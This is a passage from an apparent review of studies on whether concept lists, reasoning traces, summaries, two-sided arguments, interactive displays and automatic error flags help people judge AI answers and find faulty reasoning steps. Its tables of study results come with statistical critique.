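The readable names of features inside a network could be another way to predict its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for surprising responses to prompts, most of them from real users, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In 26 of 30 responses, for instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return. The code's inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

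A second AI, the predictor, saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could query one of three tools up to five times. One tool listed the active features of a sparse autoencoder with their descriptions, another was a natural language autoencoder, and the third was a model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. None of the tools made the predictions more accurate for any of the three leading models used as the predictor.

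The tools did affect individual predictions, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they misled the predictor. Their output usually included both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but didn't connect them. The natural language autoencoder's output described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The concept list for the pens has the same limitation.

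The predictors were again AI models, so people might do better or worse. Steerling-8B's list also gives the amount each concept adds to the next token's logit, which these tools don't supply. But to predict how the model will respond to an edited prompt, a person also has to predict which concepts the new prompt will activate, and the list for the old prompt doesn't include that.

### How many concepts a person can use

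People can also work with only a limited number of concepts at a time. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) found that participants struggled to identify concepts in images when they had too many to choose from, and that they preferred explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. Steerling-8B's library contains about a thousand times that number.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the model, not the reader, searches the library. Steerling-8B's cap of 32 named concepts per token is close to the limit people preferred, but a 20-token sentence could come with up to 640 entries, many of them repeats.

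People may be able to use far fewer concepts for prediction than they are willing to read. In the apartment experiments, people struggled to predict the output of a formula with only eight features. That formula was also simpler than a language model because its weights were the same for every apartment, whereas the active concepts in Steerling-8B change from one token to the next.

An interface could show only the five concepts that contribute most to each token. The list would be much easier to read, but the other concepts would in effect become part of the remainder, so the reader would predict from a smaller part of the computation.

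## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong

Most people who use a chatbot need to decide whether to believe the answer it has given, not predict its next one. An explanation helps with this if its readers accept more of the right answers, or fewer of the wrong ones, than they would have without it.

### Counting good and bad decisions

Suppose a user sees 100 answers from a model, half of them right, and makes these decisions (the figures are invented):

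| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 40 | 20 |
| User rejects | 10 | 30 |

This user relied on the model appropriately in 70 of the 100 decisions, accepting 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The 40-point gap between these rates measures how well the user tells right answers from wrong ones. The gap is zero for someone who accepts every answer, and averages zero for someone who decides by tossing a coin.

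False trust is the share of wrong answers among those the user accepted, here 20 out of 60, or 33%. It depends on the model as well as the user. If *a* is the share of the model's answers that are right, and the user accepts a share *r* of the right answers and *w* of the wrong ones, then

false trust = (1 − *a*) · *w* / (*a* · *r* + (1 − *a*) · *w*).

With a model that was right 90% of the time, the same user's false trust would have been only 5%, although the user would have been no better at spotting errors. Suspicious users also score well on false trust. Someone who accepts only three answers, all of them right, has a false trust of zero but has rejected 47 right answers. The gap does not depend on how often the model is right, and users can't improve it just by being suspicious.

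### Cheaper checks

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld later proposed a reason in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only if it helps them verify the answer, and that most explanations don't.

For example, suppose a model states that 8,633 is not a prime number. Checking this from scratch could take dozens of divisions. If the model adds that 8,633 is 89 × 97, the reader can check the claim with a single multiplication. A long account of how the model looked for factors might sound just as convincing, but it would not make the claim easier to check.

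Someone who falsely claims that a prime number is composite can't give factors that pass a check, because a prime has no factors except 1 and itself. Most questions lack this safeguard. A model can write a fluent argument for a wrong date or diagnosis, and a reader who can't check the argument can judge it only by its tone.

### Five ways to present an exam answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports an experiment in which people judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems were right. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow parts of a solution but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four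 of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random.

They assigned 25 people to each of five groups, although the published percentages imply that two groups ended up with 24. One group saw only the question and the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
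- an after-the-fact argument that the answer was correct, written by another model, DeepSeek-V3
- after-the-fact arguments both for and against the answer, also by DeepSeek-V3

These are the results, in per cent, with the gap in percentage points:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 | 47.3 |
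| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 43.6 |
| Argument for | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 | 40.9 |

The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct. The researchers say the only format that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones was the one that gave arguments both for and against.

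The table doesn't support this conclusion about traces. People who saw a trace accepted 75.0% of the right answers, compared with 60.4% for people who saw no explanation, but the two groups accepted almost the same share of the wrong answers. A merely persuasive text would have raised both figures. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was as wide with traces as with arguments for and against. All four formats also reduced false trust below the level for the answer alone, although the researchers write that only the two-sided format did. Only the one-sided argument comes close to their description, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but it raised acceptance of right answers by much more.

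The worry about traces still has some basis. On these figures, traces helped people recognise right answers but didn't help them catch wrong ones, and people who read a trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

### How much 25 people per group can show

These differences could also be due to chance. Each percentage for right or wrong answers rests on about 100 judgements. If every judgement were independent, the standard error of a gap would be

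√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *w*(1 − *w*)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of judgements behind each rate. This is about 6.6 points for the trace group and 7.1 for the group that saw only answers. Their gaps differ by 14.8 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 9.7, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to 34. Traces may therefore have helped a great deal or not at all. The calculation is rough, because each person made eight judgements and these are not really independent.

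The paper's appendix contains significance tests that take this into account, but every test compares a group with the one that saw arguments for and against. None compares traces with the answer alone, the comparison the headline depends on. Two of the twelve tests on people's judgements gave a *p* below the usual threshold of 0.05. People who saw only the answer judged less accurately than those who saw both sides (*p* = 0.032), and people who saw a one-sided argument were more likely to accept a wrong answer (*p* = 0.017). Neither result meets the threshold of about 0.004 that a standard correction for twelve tests would require. The appendix also gives a simpler 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between two-sided arguments and the answer alone, which runs from −2.6 to 17.0 points and so includes zero.

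Traces and two-sided arguments did not differ significantly on any measure of judgement. People shown traces judged 60.5% of answers correctly, and people shown two-sided arguments judged 60.4% correctly, compared with 53.1% for people who saw only the answer. The evidence that traces help is therefore about as strong as the evidence that two-sided arguments help.

### Explanations that feel helpful

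After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the traces, and this difference was one of the study's clearer statistical results. DeepSeek-V3 had no part in producing the answers and wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards, whereas the traces were at least part of the process.

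When people called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. People rated the trace after judging the answer, so those who had decided the answer was wrong may have been reluctant to call its reasoning helpful. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a confusing trace is a useful warning sign.

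### Law-school problems

A much larger experiment found no benefit from showing reasoning. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, with a chatbot beside the problem. They chose problems on which their two models each got five right, so anyone who always copied the AI would score five out of ten.

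| What the chatbot showed | Score out of 10 | Estimated own score | Trust in the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Full trace, then answer on request | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |
| Summary with answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |

Summaries raised trust but not scores. The sample was large enough to make a large benefit unlikely. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% interval for the effect of summaries on scores that runs from a loss of about 0.4 problems to a gain of about 0.2.

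Full traces appear to have done harm, but the group that saw them also used a different model and had to press a button to see its answer. The other two groups used GPT-5, whose full traces aren't available, so the researchers switched to a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. Its answer stayed hidden until the participant had seen the trace and pressed the button. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this pause should have encouraged people to think for themselves, which would make the low score more striking. The pause could also have hurt, since anyone who skipped the button had to work out the model's answer from a long and possibly confusing text. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the trace, the model and the button, and they treat the comparison between summaries and answers alone, which both used GPT-5, as the cleaner one.

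All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. The full-trace group overestimated its score the most, by 2.44 problems compared with 1.74 for the answer-only group, but only because its actual score was lower. In every group, people's estimates were at most very weakly related to their actual scores.

Comments from the full-trace group suggest how a trace can make it harder to judge an answer. About 35% of the group said they used the chatbot as their main source of answers, and only 21% said they worked out their own answer first and compared it with the model's reasoning. Among participants shown summaries, the shares were 28% and 29%. Some participants complained that the traces were too long and asked the chatbot to shorten them, in effect turning them into summaries.

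The scores don't show whether people accepted too many wrong answers or rejected too many right ones, because the published results don't separate the five problems the models got right from the five they got wrong. A summary could therefore have made people trust both right and wrong answers more, with the gains and losses cancelling out.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) give that breakdown for general knowledge questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people eight questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

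| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5.2 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 3.0 |

Without any support, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because of how the researchers chose the questions. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a trial run answered correctly, which is worse than chance. People's hunches tend to be wrong on such questions, so a wrong answer from Theta often matched what they already believed.

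Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as Bansal had found with earlier systems. The increase was larger for right answers, which narrowed the gap by 6.4 points, but this difference could be due to chance. Explanations also reduced how often people wanted to ask a follow-up question when Theta gave a wrong answer, from 65.3% to 27.6%, almost the same as for right answers.

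Sources worked differently, raising acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0. The difference between these effects was statistically significant. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a link gives people a way to check the answer. When sources appeared without an explanation, people opened one only about 28% of the time. Those clicks could still account for the whole drop in accepted wrong answers if a little over a third of the people who clicked changed their minds. The benefit depends on the quality of the links, since a chatbot that invents its sources would not give people a way to check its answers. Kim and colleagues found that the links in their study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong.

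Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answers they accompanied. In the Brazil example, Theta wrongly answered yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which means Brazil has about half of the people. People accepted these three wrong answers less often than wrong answers with no explanation. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the result rests on only three questions, and other features of those questions may have contributed. But it suggests that an explanation can help people reject an answer if it contains something they can easily check against the answer.

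### Flawed reasoning for a right answer

People also accept correct answers less often when the explanation is flawed. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to factual questions, each with either a correct explanation or a deliberately flawed one. In their example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed explanation first places Miami in California. People accepted 94% of answers with correct explanations and 86% of answers with flawed ones.

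In the Miami example, the answer is right with either explanation, so anyone who rejected it because of the flaw made a mistake. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that explanations help people reject wrong answers. Flawed reasoning is a good reason to doubt an answer only if the answers it comes with are usually wrong, and Puduppully and colleagues' school problems show that it can accompany many right answers too.

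The study also varied a single sentence at the end of the explanation. People accepted 96% of the model's answers when this sentence expressed certainty about the reasoning and 84% when it expressed doubt. This 12-point difference was larger than the 8-point effect of the planted flaw, although the sentence contained no evidence about the answer. Showing the explanation at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

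Sun and colleagues write that flawed explanations reduced trust more than showing no explanation did. Their design can't establish this, because every condition included an explanation, though some participants had to click to see it. Their evidence does show that people respond to the quality of the reasoning they are given.

### Arguing both sides

Two-sided explanations include a case against the answer so that readers won't simply defer to it. In an earlier test, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people checked claims that other people had written to be deceptive. They were split into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims. The test used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, which is far weaker than current models. The verdicts in its explanations were correct for 78% of the claims.

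These are the percentages of claims that people judged correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation had reached the right verdict:

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73 | 56 |

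Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations as with Wikipedia passages (74% and 73%), but they took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. The one-sided explanation made people much more accurate when it was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict alone, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. Some people may have followed the verdict and paid little attention to the reasons.

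Arguments for and against protected people from ChatGPT's mistakes, but made them less accurate on the claims it had got right. They lost 14 points on the first kind of claim and gained 21 on the second. If *a* is the share of claims on which the model is right, the two effects balance when

14 · *a* = 21 · (1 − *a*),

which gives *a* = 0.6. Two-sided arguments therefore beat a one-sided explanation only if the model is right less than about 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right more often than that, so seeing both sides made people less accurate overall.

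The exam study gives a similar break-even point. Compared with a one-sided argument, showing arguments for and against lowered acceptance of right answers by 6.3 points and of wrong answers by 11.1, so the two effects cancel out when the model is right about 64% of the time. The researchers had set the model's accuracy at 50%, which favours the two-sided format. Both break-even points are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that a format that looks best with an unreliable model may be a poor choice for a reliable one.

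The two formats also differed. The exam study showed people the model's answer and then the case for and against it, while Si and colleagues showed no overall verdict, so their participants had to choose a side themselves. They often chose the argument that seemed stronger, but about a quarter of their written reasons mentioned that both arguments supported the same conclusion. This happened because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side, which gave participants a clue to the right answer.

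An argument against an answer may contain no real evidence. For one calculus problem in the exam study, DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong, without showing that the model had made any of them. Such arguments don't seem to have made readers more suspicious of answers overall, since people who saw both sides accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer. The answers they accepted seem to have been correct more often, though the sample was small.

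### Where the studies disagree

The exam and law-school studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the exam study, the share of correct judgements was about 4 percentage points higher with summaries, with a margin of error of about 10 points. In the law-school study, it was 0.7 points lower. Both results are compatible with summaries having little or no effect.

The conflicting results for full traces are harder to attribute to chance. Correct judgements rose by about 7 points in the exam study, while scores fell by about 7 in the law-school study. The change of model and the hidden answer may explain the difference. Participants in the law-school study may also have been able to do more without help. Few people can solve an engineering entrance exam in their head, but a careful reader can often solve a logic problem, and a long trace may distract them from doing so.

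The exam study contains a hint of this. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. These are the percentages of answers they then judged correctly:

| Participant's own assessment | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 80.0 | 79.2 | 63.6 |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4 | 51.8 | 61.7 |
| Can't solve it | 46.7 | 57.0 | 58.9 |

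People who thought they knew the answer did worse with a trace and about the same with a summary, as in the law-school study. People who were less sure did better with a trace. Judging by the percentages, the top row has only about 35 judgements for both the trace and the answer alone, so the drop from 80.0% to 63.6% could easily be chance. A larger experiment could test whether a trace's effect depends on expertise by giving the same traces to experts and novices.

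The kind of explanation matters too. For the general-knowledge questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Its explanations therefore resembled the one-sided arguments in the exam study, and they had similar effects. Acceptance of right answers rose by 11.0 points in one study and 13.6 in the other, and acceptance of wrong answers rose by 4.6 and 3.8. Traces did not raise acceptance of wrong answers in the exam study. One possible reason, which nobody has tested directly, is that traces, written while the model is still working on a problem, sometimes include doubts that explanations written to defend an answer leave out.

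Payment may also have contributed. The exam study paid people for each correct judgement, while the law-school study offered a bonus for estimating their own scores correctly, which gave them no financial reason to solve more problems.

The way most of these studies fixed the AI's accuracy limits what they can say about everyday use. In the exam, law-school and general-knowledge studies, half of the answers were wrong by design. This makes errors common enough to study, but current models are right far more often on many questions, and a user who rejects a right answer also pays a price. Someone who accepts everything is correct as often as the model is. Judging answers individually does better than this only if

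(1 − *a*) · (1 − *w*) > *a* · (1 − *r*),

that is, if the user catches more wrong answers than they mistakenly reject right ones. With the acceptance rates of the people who saw traces, this holds only when the model is right less than about 65% of the time. With arguments for and against the limit is about 62%, and with the answer alone about 54%. People would probably accept more answers from a model they knew to be reliable, and in medicine one accepted error may cost more than many needless rejections. But if both mistakes are equally costly and people judge as they did in the exam study, anyone using a model that is right 90% of the time would do better to accept every answer than to judge each one from its explanation.

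## Whether people can find the faulty step

A reader may notice that a trace contains an error but be unable to find the faulty step, or may object to a correct trace.

Researchers have to measure all three, because a reader who objects to every trace notices every error but also raises a false alarm on every correct trace.

### Planted and natural errors

To score readers, researchers have to know which step is wrong, so they usually plant a single error in a correct trace. If they show the original to some people and the altered version to others, they can measure the rate of false alarms as well as the rate of detection.

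The errors that models make on their own are harder to locate. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 step-by-step solutions to very hard physics questions from three leading models. In a pilot, six people annotated 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first false one. If careful annotators disagree this often, researchers can't fairly count a reader's choice of step as wrong.

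Annotators sometimes agree much better. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people marked the critical mistake in failed runs of AI agents. Their agreement on one set of tasks was 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On longer runs with more code it was 0.67, even though the researchers had kept only runs on which at least two of the three agreed. A model had also suggested a step in advance, which may have made the annotators' choices more similar.

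Many natural errors don't affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined 61 faulty steps in one model's traces for competition mathematics and found that 39 did not contribute to the final answer. Across the traces it studied, this mostly happened because the model had changed its approach or corrected itself. Planted errors are usually in short traces with no other mistakes or backtracking, so people probably find them more easily than they would find natural errors in a long trace.

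### Six formats for the same problem

Lim and colleagues used planted errors to compare six formats for presenting GPT-5's reasoning. They started with 140 problems in school mathematics, logic and factual questions, and kept 27 that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six formats. The reasoning traces averaged about four steps. For the error task, they planted one wrong calculation or false premise in each of 42 traces from nine of these problems.

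Each of the 50 participants, recruited in university classes, judged one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. They could choose a step, "No error" or "I cannot determine". Choosing a step or "I cannot determine" counted as noticing an error. The "located" column covers only people who chose a step.

| Format | What the reader sees | Noticed | Located | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
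|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard I/O | A direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Zero-shot CoT | Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Self-consistency | Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
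| Least-to-Most | Smaller questions, answered in order | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its application | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

People noticed more than 90% of the errors in every format. The study's design made errors easy to notice, because people saw the same problem six times and could compare a faulty version with a correct one. The formats differed much more in how well people located the error.

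Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that help them less. The votes are weak evidence for this, since only two more people chose Plan-and-Solve than plain steps (13 to 11). But the two formats were about equally popular even though people located far fewer errors with Plan-and-Solve. The difference in false alarms between them is only three judgements and could easily be due to chance.

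The difference in how often people located the error is harder to dismiss. An exact test comparing plain steps with Plan-and-Solve would give a *p* of about 0.004 if every judgement were independent. But the judgements for each of these formats come from only six faulty traces, so one or two confusing errors could account for much of the difference. None of the 12 people who located an error in a Plan-and-Solve trace also identified its type correctly, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps, so the errors planted in the Plan-and-Solve traces may have been less clear.

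For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors in only two formats, Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, because the other four did not allow a clean edit. Those two formats were therefore tested on a different mix of errors from the others.

Whether people find an error may depend less on the amount of structure than on how close each claim is to the calculation that uses it. Plain steps and Least-to-Most keep the two together, and people located 40 of the 43 errors in them (93%) in the table. Plan-and-Solve and Buffer of Thoughts separate the general approach from the calculation, and people located 24 of 44 (55%). For example, a plan for the pens might include "divide the pens into groups of four", and a later line might calculate 12 / 4 = 3. The false premise is in the plan, but a reader could reasonably blame the line that uses it. This explanation is a guess made after seeing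 the results, and a new experiment would have to test it.

The extra structure also didn't make it obvious which steps mattered. In a separate task with correct answers, 60% of participants saw a change of approach in the Plan-and-Solve trace, hardly more than the 58% who saw one in plain steps. In all formats, participants agreed little on which step led most directly to the answer.

### Interactive displays

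A second experiment found that restructuring a trace helped. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, recruited 129 undergraduates, excluded four for unusual completion times and assigned each student to one of four displays:

- **Plain text.** The problem, the steps and the answer, one below the other.
- **Interactive text.** The same steps, shown one at a time.
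- **Interactive code.** Each step as a line of simplified code, beside a panel that tracks the variables.
- **Interactive graph.** Quantities as boxes, joined by lines that stand for operations.

All three interactive displays also showed the problem and a summary of its key numbers beside the steps, and gave each quantity its own colour. Every student checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems. Each solution had four to seven steps. Nine solutions contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a wrong unit or a missing step.

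| Display | Judged correctly (%) | Faulty step located (%) | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine in ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything without reading it would have scored 90%, more than any group did. The interactive displays could therefore have raised scores by making students more suspicious. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study has too little data to measure false alarms well.

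Asking students to locate the faulty step is a better test, since a student who suspected an error and guessed among four to seven steps would rarely pick the right one. Students did this better with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text, and the differences were statistically significant. Differences in time between pairs of displays were not significant. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, location and time, which is almost certainly a copying error, but it gives separate figures for the comparisons between displays.

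The graph had the best scores, but the evidence doesn't show that the graph format itself helped. Interactive text, which kept the reasoning as written steps, achieved 13 points of the graph's 19-point gain in locating the faulty step. The three interactive displays did not differ significantly in accuracy. Most of the benefit may therefore come from features they share, especially showing the problem's numbers beside each step, so readers can check them without scrolling or remembering. This would also fit Lim and colleagues' results, where people did best when each claim was close to its calculation.

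Colour alone is probably not the reason. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link a trace to the facts it uses from the question. People with highlights decided about 25% faster whether an answer was correct, and they accepted correct answers more often (84.5% against 78.8%). But they were worse at rejecting wrong answers, so the highlights seem to have made answers look better supported.

The students' ratings mostly agreed with their performance. They rated plain text lowest and were most satisfied with the graph. However, they rated the code display as the most engaging, although it was not the best for finding errors, so people's ratings don't reliably identify the more useful display.

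### Overviews of long traces

These experiments used solutions that fit on one screen, but a reasoning model may write hundreds of lines. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) asked nine experienced users how they look for errors in such long traces. Some first judged whether the plan was reasonable, some went to the key assumptions and results, and one looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Some checked claims with a web search or their own knowledge. Several complained that traces were too long and had no summary, and four said they could not connect premises to conclusions when the model kept changing direction.

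A summary with expandable sections would meet several of these needs. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents two such displays for traces by DeepSeek-R1. Another language model divides the trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the solution, and summarises each one. One display shows the phases as large blocks and the other as a timeline. Readers can click through to the original text in both.

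Eighteen people each used every display and the raw text once, with a different problem each time. Their summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with the displays, compared with 1 with the raw text. They also found the displays easier to use, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of them. The displays didn't save a significant amount of time, perhaps because clicking and exploring took up the time saved on reading.

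With the displays, participants' typical error in estimating what share of the trace the model had spent on checking fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3. But the displays stated that share, so participants only had to read it off.

Felder and colleagues asked people to find the step at which the model became confident of its answer, which was the closest they came to testing whether people could find an error. Thirteen people succeeded with the blocks, 11 with raw text and 8 with the timeline. The problems were easy, and nearly everyone judged the answer correctly in every condition (17 of 18 people with the blocks, 17 with raw text and 16 with the timeline). An overview can therefore make a long trace more pleasant to read and easier to summarise without making a particular step easier to find.

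There is also no good evidence that showing less text is enough to help people find the faulty step. In Lim and colleagues' study, people located fewer errors in direct answers than in plain steps. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it appeared. None of the experiments covered here shortened a trace while leaving everything else unchanged.

### Automatic flags

Software could instead point the reader to steps that may be wrong. Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, which splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to work out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It checks factual claims with a web search. For logical claims, it translates the sentences into formulas and uses a solver to test whether the conclusion follows. The display marks suspect steps in red and draws lines from each to the later steps that rely on it.

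In one example, a mathematics student followed a wrong answer back through a 97-step trace to a faulty subtraction. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands, but it did not reduce the thousands digit. In another, a user saw the model describe a baseball statistic as uncertain and later treat it as established without checking it.

The flags themselves are often wrong. Two measures describe them:

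precision = flagged steps that are faulty / all flagged steps,

recall = faulty steps that are flagged / all faulty steps.

On 13 traces that people had annotated sentence by sentence, ReasonDiag had an average recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.31. If 10 of 100 steps were faulty, software with these rates would flag 8 of them along with about 18 correct ones. A reader who checked only the flagged steps would check about 26 instead of 100, but would miss two errors. Asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong gave fewer false flags (a precision of 0.43) but found fewer errors (a recall of 0.66).

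Many of ReasonDiag's false flags come in long runs, because a mistaken flag on one step spreads to every step that depends on it. In one trace, it flagged 18 steps in a row after a web search returned a claim that was similar but not equivalent to the model's true statement. The lines between steps can help a reader trace such a run to its source, although some users found them too dense to follow.

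Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Chen and colleagues say that it works better than reading plain text, but they had no one use plain text for comparison, and they report neither accuracy nor time. The rating shows that people liked the system, but the other studies give reason to distrust that kind of evidence.

Other flagging methods also need human checking. *ARBOR* (2026) flags several kinds of failure in long traces, including needless repetition and abandoned approaches. Four annotators reviewed flags from this method and confirmed 110 of the 176 on which they reached a decision (63%).

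A flag can also point to a specific step for the wrong reason. Yeadon and colleagues had eight AI models look for errors in the physics solutions. Showing the models the correct answer made them much better at flagging solutions with wrong answers. There was no sign that it helped with the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, where comparing answers can't expose the error.

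The researchers then gave seven of the models 50 sound solutions and told them that a different, wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions they flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, the models marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as faulty, although none of those steps contained an error.

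## Whether people can correct the output by changing a step

A reader who has found a faulty step may want to repair it and get a better answer. Suppose a trace for the 12 pens correctly counts four groups, then states that four times 2 is 6, and the model answers 6 euros. A correction succeeds only if it meets four conditions:

1. **The person finds the right step.** The mistake is in the multiplication, not the grouping.
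2. **The person knows the right value.** Four times 2 is 8.
3. **The model responds to the change.** Its answer goes from 6 to 8.
4. **Nothing else breaks.** If the model also gave the right price for 15 pens, that price stays the same.

If each of the four conditions held in 80% of the cases that met the earlier ones, 41% of corrections (0.8⁴) would succeed. Most experiments test one or two conditions and arrange for the others to hold, so their success rates are probably higher than a user's would be.

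### Experts who never err

Koh and colleagues' x-ray classifier became more accurate when software replaced its predicted concepts with the dataset's true labels. Many later studies use the same method. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, reports that accuracy rises steadily as software corrects more groups of concepts. These tests show that the model responds to corrections, but they simulate an expert who always knows the right value.

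The "human intervention" test in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) would require even more knowledge from a person. The model classifies an image from a written caption, and in the test, software adds the top-ranked concept of the correct class to that caption. This raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. A person would already have to know the correct class to choose that concept.

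Changing concept values to match true labels can introduce new errors. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), software raised the value of every concept that the labels marked as present in a bird photograph. This fixed 60.67% of the model's errors but made 9.92% of its correct answers wrong. Correct answers had outnumbered errors by about three to one, so the edits fixed roughly 830 answers and made roughly 440 wrong.

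Leakage is one cause of such damage. If the decimals of a concept's value carry extra information, overwriting the value erases it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* found that standard bottleneck models can make more errors after software corrects several concepts. *Measuring What Matters* isolated the cause in a model trained on machine-labelled concepts. Correcting every concept the model was unsure of lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Replacing the model's probabilities with its own yes-or-no answers, which corrects nothing, lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

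### An expert who is right 80% of the time

The same researchers varied who makes the corrections. Their models sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types by features such as the shape of the head. An ordinary network got 88% right. These are the percentages for a standard concept bottleneck that had all the relevant concepts:

| Who corrects the concepts | No corrections | Up to 1 per robot | Up to 3 | All uncertain concepts |
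|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Simulated expert, 80% accurate | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Language model | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |

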